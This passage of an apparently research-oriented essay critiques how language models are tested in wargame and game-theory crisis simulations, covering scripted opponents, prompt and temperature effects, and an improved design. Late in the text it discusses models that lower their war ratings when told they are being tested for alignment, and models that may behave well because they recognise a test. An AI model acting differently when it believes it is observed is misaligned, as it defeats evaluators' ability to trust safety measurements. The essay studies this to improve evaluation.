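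If each hawk independently had a 20 percent chance of starting a war, two hawks would produce one in 36 percent of games, or about 7 in 20, which is too few to explain the increase from 4 to 14. Azuristan's hawk may have been more likely to start a war than Crimsonia's, but Hogan and Brennen did not test a hawkish Azuristan against a dovish Crimsonia. The moderator may also have been more likely to describe a war after reading two aggressive plans. Because it was instructed to include unexpected consequences, it could even have described a war that neither leader had ordered.

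A model given a hawkish persona is a less reliable opponent than a scripted hawk, because the model has to interpret the instruction in each situation and its interpretation may vary between runs. A leader told to avoid war above all else might offer concessions or might mobilise troops as a deterrent. In a longer game, mobilising could provoke the other side to attack, and an experimenter who relied on the persona label would record this as an attack on a dovish opponent.

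Hogan and Brennen contrast their result with Lamparth and colleagues' finding that models ignored player backgrounds. The two findings are compatible because Hogan and Brennen told each national leader what goal to pursue, while Lamparth and colleagues described the character of people on a team. The hawk and dove results show that changing a player's goal can make war more likely, but they do not show how the model is inclined to act without such a goal or what it believes about the other side.

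### Attacks before any evidence about the opponent

The opponents in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* have no persona or script. In the basic version, two agents choose each period whether to attack or do nothing, without knowing how many periods there will be. The prompt ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. Of the 80 games, 52 ended in war, 51 of them in the first period and one in the second.

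Almost every attacker had therefore seen no moves by its opponent. Scripting the opponent as a hawk or dove would not have changed those opening attacks, because the game would have ended before the model could observe the opponent's behavior. The attacks reflect the payoffs, the model's disposition and whatever it expected from the prompt alone.

The war rate of 65 percent also makes the individual agents look more aggressive than they were, because one attack is enough to start a war. One side attacked in 25 of the wars and both sides attacked in 27, so 79 of the 160 agents (49 percent) attacked. Anthropic's Sonnet had no wars in its 20 games. Among the other three models, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini, 66 percent of agents attacked.

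Some of the models' written reasoning suggests fear as a motive for attacking. In one game, GPT-5 explained that attacking would guarantee it avoided the worst payoff. Sonnet instead did nothing, to signal cooperation and see whether the other side would respond. But as in any prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs give players a reason to attack out of greed as well as fear.

The study classified 50.8 percent of the reasoning entries from the basic games as arguments for cooperation over an unknown number of periods and 27.9 percent as precautionary. These percentages are less helpful than they seem because they mostly describe agents that did not attack. Two agents each wrote one entry per period, so a peaceful game produced 20 entries over ten periods, while a game with a war in the first period produced only two. The 28 peaceful games therefore supplied about 560 of the 666 entries.

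Two other versions of the game suggest that expectations mattered. With a third agent, 81 percent of games ended in war. Some increase was likely with one more potential attacker, but the share of agents that attacked also rose, from 49 to 62 percent. The models may have assigned a higher probability to being attacked when they had two opponents instead of one. They may also have reacted to the revised description of the payoffs.

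First-period wars fell from 51 to 33 in the version with communication. The agents could read each other's messages only in later periods, so reassurance from the other side could not have influenced the first move. Unless the difference was due to chance, knowing that they would be able to communicate must have made some agents more willing to wait.

*Age of LLM* tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in a longer game, but its rules make attacks even harder to interpret. Of the 36 matches played under the later versions of the rules, 78 percent ended in nuclear victories. Each side's uranium supply is secret, and launches take effect simultaneously at the end of a turn. A player scores 3 points if it alone launches, and 0 if both launch or if it is destroyed without launching.

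Once a player can launch, launching never lowers its score. If the opponent launches in the same turn, the player scores 0 whatever it does. If the opponent does not, launching earns the maximum score of 3. The best choice is therefore the same whether the player expects peace or an attack, so a launch does not show whether the player acted from fear or hostility. *Age of LLM* likewise attributes the pattern largely to the rules rather than to a failure of deterrence.

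### Prompts that change every side at once

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reran part of the eight-nation game that Rivera and colleagues had used, with one model playing all the nations. To reduce escalation, it separately tested a prompt that asked the model to reflect on de-escalation and a much lower temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Each reduced violent escalation by more than 80 percent and posturing by more than 40 percent.

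The temperature result suggests that much of the violence did not come from the model's usual choices. A model picks its most likely answer more often at a low temperature, so violence should not have fallen so far if it had been that answer. But lowering the temperature also gave every nation seven calmer neighbours. A nation may have attacked less because its own choices had changed, because it had less to respond to, or both. Scripted neighbours would have followed the same script at both temperatures.

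*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) changed the description of the threat in a simulation of American pressure to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented an American acquisition of Greenland as a real possibility. Prompts that emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination returned escalation to near its original level.

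The coercion prompt means something different for each role. It gives a model playing Denmark reason to expect pressure, so that model might escalate in self-defence. A model playing the United States may interpret the same prompt as a suggestion about what to do. Averaging across roles combines these effects. After the opening moves, each model also responds to others given the same prompt, so one early threat can lead to several more.

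Adl and Williams use inverse game theory to estimate, from the models' observed actions, how much weight each model gives to material gain, reciprocity, equality, norms and keeping its commitments. They report that models from Chinese developers weigh power differently from Western ones.

These estimates come closer to measuring disposition than a count of hostile actions does, but a model's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its preferences. A model playing Denmark can make exactly the same moves whether it mobilises because it expects an invasion or to punish an earlier threat. The researchers would need to know what each model expected the United States to do to tell these motives apart.

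## Where the design misleads and what can be repaired

Coded hawks and doves would fill the largest gap in the evidence from crisis simulations, but a comparison between them can still mislead. Experimenters can fix some, but not all, of the comparison's faults by changing the design.

### Models that attack before the script has moved

A model that attacks on its first move has not yet seen how the scripted opponent behaves. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, for example, any attack ended the game, so a scripted dove could not have prevented the first-period wars. The simplest repair is to let play continue after an attack, but that is impossible when the attack is a nuclear launch that destroys the other side.

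An experimenter can instead allow the model only peaceful moves for the first three rounds. The restriction has to apply to the model alone, because a hawk under the same restriction would look like a dove during those rounds.

Another option is to show the model a record of earlier rounds. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) prompted Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model, with every possible record of three rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and measured the model's probability of defecting in the fourth. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there were 64 records.

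The 64 histories contain eight matched pairs that are useful for studying opponents. In each pair, the model's three moves are the same, but the opponent attacked three times in one history and never in the other. Those three moves therefore can't explain a difference between the two.

Chojnacki used the histories to test steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its internal activity. In one test, Gemma-2B's average probability of defecting was 22 percent with a pattern associated with sacrifice added and 69 percent with it subtracted. The opponent's record was the same in both cases, so steering caused the difference, although it could have altered the model's expectations as well as its preferences.

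One drawback of a written record is that the model did not choose the moves attributed to it. Averaging over all 64 histories also gives equal weight to situations that a live game might never produce, and against tit-for-tat only eight can occur. A written record cannot show how a model behaves when it has no evidence, so experimenters should report the opening move of a live game separately.

### Hawks that leave the model behind

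A hawk threatens the model and also lowers its score. Suppose an experimenter forces a model to show restraint for three rounds of an assurance game with payoffs of R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Against a dove, each player then has 12 points. Against a hawk, the model has 0 and the hawk has 9. If the model attacks the hawk in the fourth round, it may be defending itself or trying to make up the nine-point gap.

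A model's position in the game can by itself greatly change how it acts. In Touchent's game, Claude Opus 4.6 usually launched nuclear weapons when its side was losing but never when the sides were level.

Leaving the scores out of the prompt does not solve the problem, because the model can calculate them from the moves. The experimenter could start the model with 12 points and the hawk with 3, so that both have 12 after the forced opening. But this equalises the scores for only one decision, because the gap can reopen in the next round.

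Varying the position and the opponent separately is more informative. The model would play against both the hawk and the dove when it is behind, level and ahead. If it attacks only because it is losing, it should attack the dove as often as the hawk when it is equally far behind.

In many crisis simulations, the position also depends on an AI referee that decides what each move achieves, so the same attack could succeed in one run and fail in another. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) tested an AI-refereed exercise with the dice held fixed, so any change in the outcome came from the referee. The method of judging determined how often each referee gave inconsistent rulings, and switching to a different AI referee added about 3 points of disagreement. The safest repair for a comparison of scripts is to calculate consequences with a coded rule. If the scenario needs a referee, the experimenter can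 submit the same scripted moves several times to measure how much the rulings vary.

### Scripts that return the model's own conduct

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger respond to the model's moves, so one chance attack can make the model look more aggressive than it is. To help correct this, the experimenter can record the script's moves in a live game and replay them to a fresh copy of the model. Psychologists call this a yoked control.

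Suppose two copies of a model each play ten rounds against tit-for-tat. Both imitate its previous move, but only one opens with an attack. That copy attacks five times, and the other never attacks.

Now the experimenter replays tit-for-tat's moves from the hostile game to the peaceful copy. The peaceful copy then attacks in rounds 3, 5, 7 and 9, just as the other copy did. The difference between the two copies shrinks from five attacks to one, the opening move.

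Replay can also show whether a model responds to consequences. Unlike live tit-for-tat, a recording of its moves stays the same whatever the model does. If the model attacks more often against the recording than in the live game, it may have learned that its attacks go unpunished. But the model may also be reacting to apparent provocation, because an attack that was retaliation in the original game can look unprovoked in the replay. The experimenter can check this by comparing only the rounds in which the model has just made the same move in both games.

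The model's own record remains a problem even in a replay. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that a model's own last move generally influenced its next move more than its partner's last move did. A model that attacked early might therefore keep attacking to stay consistent. The eight matched pairs avoid this problem because they hold the model's record fixed. Reversed pairs, which would hold the opponent's record fixed and vary the model's, would directly measure how strongly the model tends to stay consistent with its earlier moves.

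### Settings that matter more than the opponent

A short addition to the prompt can change behaviour as much as a new opponent can. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* used Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and ran the eight-nation game from its neutral opening ten times for each of the following changes.

| Change | Average escalation score per nation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
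| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to reflect on aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to reflect on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The prompt was about 1,800 words long, and each addition was under 50. Adding a summary of escalation research, without asking the model to reflect, reduced the average score by only 8 percent.

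The study concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature because users can easily control escalation. But if 50 words can more than halve a model's escalation, a different 50 might increase it, and the objective League and Dawson gave Red may have done so.

A low temperature does not guarantee consistent behaviour either. In a preliminary experiment, Chojnacki had Mixtral 8x7B play 250 prisoner's dilemma games of up to 50 rounds against random opponents, at a temperature of 0.1. Against the dove, which never defects, Mixtral sometimes defected on more than 60 percent of its moves and sometimes almost never. The dove behaved identically in every game, so the difference must have come from chance in Mixtral's choices and their effect on its later ones.

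If games against the same script split into two kinds, an average describes neither. Experimenters should therefore run many games per script and report how the results are distributed. Lowering the temperature until every game is the same would only hide this variation by repeating one of the possible games.

Even the units of the payoffs can affect how a model plays. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by a common factor, testing ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the best responses unchanged, so a player that cares only about its score should not change its behaviour. The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten scales.

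| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

Grok's range of 64 points is as large as many differences between opponents. But each model played a copy of itself, so a small change in Grok's tendency to cooperate could have grown as the two copies responded to each other. Running the ten scales against a dove would remove this feedback and show how much of the change came from the numbers themselves.

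The study also gave each player a one-line personality, and the results cast doubt on using prompts to create hawks and doves. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". Qwen3 did so at every scale, by an average of 68 points at the eight larger ones. The study does not establish why, but the prompt presents the game as a criminal interrogation, so the models may have taken a "cooperative" suspect to be one who helps the police.

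The language of the prompt can have a similar effect, as it did in Touchent's nuclear game. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) compared models' moves with known strategies and found that play in Arabic most often resembled constant defection, followed by play in Vietnamese. The languages ranked similarly for every model, and the paper concludes from this that language matters more than the choice of model. But the similar rankings show only that the effect of language is consistent, not that it is larger than the differences between models. In the payoff-scaling study, the most cooperative language differed between models.

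Some apparent effects of language may come from errors in the prompts. The payoff-scaling study used the prompts that Buscemi and colleagues had written for FAIRGAME. All five language versions describe the payoffs as penalties, but the Arabic and Chinese ones tell the player to maximise a reward. A model that followed this instruction literally could seek the largest penalty. Language comparisons in FAIRGAME itself may have the same problem.

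Repeating one set-up many times does not fix these problems. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. The repair is to run both the hawk and the dove under several temperatures, wordings and payoff scales, and to check whether the difference between opponents persists across these changes, which should not matter.

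The difference between the two attack rates may change even if their ratio stays the same. Suppose a model attacks the hawk 80 percent of the time and the dove 20 percent. If a calmer prompt halves both rates, the opponent effect also halves, from 60 to 30 percentage points. This is another reason to report both rates. An experimenter must also use the same model version throughout. League and Dawson suggest using locally stored models for this, although the newest commercial models may not be available for local storage.

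### Models that recognise the game or the test

A model that works out from a few moves that it faces tit-for-tat is doing what the experiment requires. It is a problem if the model instead recognises a textbook example and repeats the textbook's advice without considering the actual payoffs. League and Dawson found a historical version of this problem in a set of Napoleonic wargames. France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game, so scripting Russia as a hawk or a dove would have made no difference.

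Neutral labels are a partial remedy. Affonso used them and varied the order of the options, but a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is still easy to recognise. Affonso also planned to test different cover stories but did not run those tests at scale.

Changing the numbers can disguise the game further. For example, multiplying the assurance-game payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 by 7 and adding 3 gives 31, 24, 17 and 3. Attacking still has the higher expected payoff only when the chance of being attacked is above one third. Since models can respond to the numbers themselves, the experimenter should use several versions and compare the results.

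Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, take this further by having a program generate new games. They argue that fixed, well-known games may become too easy as models improve and may be a poor guide to the varied situations that models meet in use. However, GENSTRAT's games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. A study of escalation would have to generate games in which mutual restraint can benefit both sides.

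Models may also behave differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each scenario gave a low or high value for the probability of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost, making 32 combinations. Every model rated each combination ten times with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it.

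The sentence reduced the average rating by about two-thirds, from 20.7 to 7.3. All 20 models gave lower ratings with it. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average fell the least, by 5.4 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell the most, by 26.8 points to 0.06.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models, but when it was included, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12. The ranking changed mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. After adjusting for the narrower range of ratings, Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight the models gave to civilian deaths.

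A similar sentence could distort a comparison of hawks and doves even if it were identical in both conditions. If it makes a model stop attacking altogether, the opponent effect is zero, and the experimenter can't tell how the model would have treated the two scripts without the sentence. If the model still attacks sometimes, the sentence may have changed how much the opponent's behaviour affects its decisions.

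The models in Chupilkin's experiment could have taken the sentence as an instruction to follow human values, so the results do not show that they were hiding their real intentions. The experiment also did not separate the effect of the word "tested" from that of "alignment" or "human values", and the models had no opponent whose moves they could observe.

Chupilkin recommends comparing tests that announce their purpose with tests that make it less obvious. This comparison measures the effect of the announcement, but the repair is partial because a model may still recognise an unannounced test, for example from an opponent that makes the same move in every round and a prompt that demands a one-letter answer.

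Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluators have to allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. Such a model might spare a dove because it expects researchers to read the results. No choice of script can rule that out, since the model would be responding to the experimenter as well as to its opponent.

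### Opponents that bargain, bluff and learn

In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2's rivals seemed to learn that they could exploit its restraint. A simple scripted opponent cannot learn this, and if GPT-5.2 had faced one scripted to be peaceful, the same restraint would have looked like a success.

Free play between models also brings out behaviour that a fixed script does not. In *Age of LLM*, models bluffed and concealed information, but the results do not show whether these are stable traits or products of the game's rules. Each model played 3 to 15 matches, and the mix of opponents varied. *Age of LLM* recommends at least 20 matches per pairing, with the players switching sides, and proposes tracking the difference between a model's stated beliefs and the true state of the board on every turn.

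An experimenter can script some of this behaviour. For example, a program could threaten to attack if the model mobilises, then carry out the threat in half of the games. The model would have to judge whether the threat was credible, and the experimenter would know how reliable it was. A program can also learn, as one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's coded players did. Open-ended bargaining is harder to script because a program cannot have a prepared answer to every proposal.

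Researchers still largely don't know whether results against scripted opponents predict results against other models. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) argues that earlier evaluations mostly used fixed settings or reported only final scores. Those evaluations therefore provide limited evidence about how a model changes its strategy when it has information about an adaptive opponent.

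Some researchers have tested the same models against both scripts and other models. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested against two bots also played rock-paper-scissors against each other and themselves, but that game has no peaceful move, so it can't show whether restraint towards a script carries over to model opponents. Affonso's data are more suitable, because 16 of his models played prisoner's dilemmas, Chicken and assurance games against both kinds of opponent. He has published the complete dataset, so other researchers could make the comparison without running new games.

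Researchers would need to check more than whether the model that cooperates most with scripts also cooperates most with other models. Suppose Model E shows restraint 95 percent of the time after its opponent does, and Model F does so 80 percent of the time. After an attack, each shows restraint only 5 percent of the time. Both would look peaceful against a scripted dove, which always shows restraint.

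If they play each other, each model's restraint depends on the other's previous move. Let e and f be their long-run rates of restraint:

e = 0.05 + 0.90f

f = 0.05 + 0.75e

The solution is e = 0.29 and f = 0.27, so both models attack on more than 70 percent of their moves. This happens without either model becoming more hostile, because each occasionally attacks without provocation, the other usually retaliates, and the two rarely return to peace.

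This calculation tests whether the results carry over. An experimenter can measure the response rates against a random opponent, use them to predict how two models will behave, and then let them play each other. If the models attack much more or less often than predicted, they are responding to something beyond the last move, such as a longer pattern or a guess about how the other model reasons.

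Playing against models also differs from facing human leaders. Panda and Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks (2026), argue that games between models can help explain the models but reveal little about a nuclear conflict under human control. League and Dawson agree that we learn much more from such games about models than about how people would fight, but they still consider the games worth running because future decisions may come from people and AI systems working together.

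### What control can establish

Despite these differences from real crises, the design can still support narrow causal claims. If an experimenter replaces a dove with a hawk, keeps everything else the same and sees a model's attacks rise by 60 points, the change of opponent caused the rise in that game, even if neither opponent resembles a real government.

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) defends the simplicity of its own game, which has three agents, no communication and only one kind of loss, elimination. The researchers kept the game simple so that they could change one rule at a time and attribute the effect to that rule. They limit their findings to the seven model versions they tested.

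Exposing a failure is much easier than certifying that an agent is safe. One attack on a dove proves that a model can attack a peaceful opponent. If the model never attacks in 50 independent games, its true attack rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent, because a model with that rate has a 5 percent chance of completing 50 games without attacking. A model with that rate would attack in about 58 of 1,000 similar crises.

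Even this limit applies only if later crises resemble the test. It does not cover a new prompt, an opponent that learns, or a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test. *Institutional Red-Teaming* proposes certificates that require recertification, since newer versions of a model may behave differently. Recertification addresses changes to the model, but it does not fix a test that omits the situation in which the model fails.

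### A better experiment

An improved experiment could use three games, four scripts and two levels of information about the opponent. The payoffs below are in the order T, R, P, S.

| Part of the design | Versions |
|---|---|
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0), Chicken (5, 3, 0, 1), assurance game (3, 4, 2, 0) |
| Script | Hawk, dove, tit-for-tat, random opponent that attacks 30% of the time |
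| Information about the script | The prompt states the rule, or the model has to infer it |

This makes 24 conditions. In all of them, the prompt should identify the other player as a computer program. Otherwise, revealing the rule would also reveal that the other player is not a person, and the experimenter could not tell which piece of information had changed the model's behaviour.

Each condition would have 96 games, divided equally among eight settings. The settings combine two sets of neutral labels, two payoff scales, and prompts with or without a sentence saying that the game is a test. After each round, the game would have a 90 percent chance of continuing, so games would average ten rounds. The experimenter would draw the game lengths in advance and use the same lengths in every condition.

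With 96 games per condition, the 95 percent confidence interval for a difference between two scripts would extend at most 14 percentage points in either direction. The whole design requires 2,304 games per model, or about 23,000 moves, which is modest compared with the more than 800,000 decisions that Affonso's study collected.

Before every move, a separate copy of the model would forecast the chance of an attack, and its answer would not be fed back into the game.

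The following table shows how three simple players would treat a hawk and a dove if they knew the script.

| Player | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the most points | Attacks both | Attacks only the dove | Attacks only the hawk |
| Repays hostility and restraint in kind | Attacks only the hawk | Attacks only the hawk | Attacks only the hawk |
| Always attacks | Attacks both | Attacks both | Attacks both |

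Chicken distinguishes these three players. To tell frightened models from hostile ones, researchers can use the assurance game together with the forecasts and the prompt that states the dove's rule.

Play against the random opponent shows whether the model uses the payoffs. When the opponent attacks 30 percent of the time, restraint is the better choice in the assurance game and attack is better in the other two. The opponent's moves also give a clean measure of the model's conditional response.

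Two sets of control games would deal with the effects of feedback and score. In the first, the opponent would replay the moves that tit-for-tat made when the model had to infer the rule, with 96 games for each payoff structure and 288 in all. The condition in which the prompt states the rule would have no replay, because a recording does not follow tit-for-tat and the statement would be false. In the second set, the model would play the assurance game against the hawk and the dove, starting either 12 points ahead or 12 points behind. With 96 games for each combination of opponent and starting score, this set would add 384 games and bring the total to 2,976.

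The experimenter could then retell the assurance game as a story about a border crisis, with the same payoffs and scripts, and use code to calculate the consequences. If a model spared the dove in the abstract game but attacked it in the crisis, the story would have caused the difference. Finally, the experimenter could pair the models with each other and compare their attack rates with those predicted from their responses to the random opponent.
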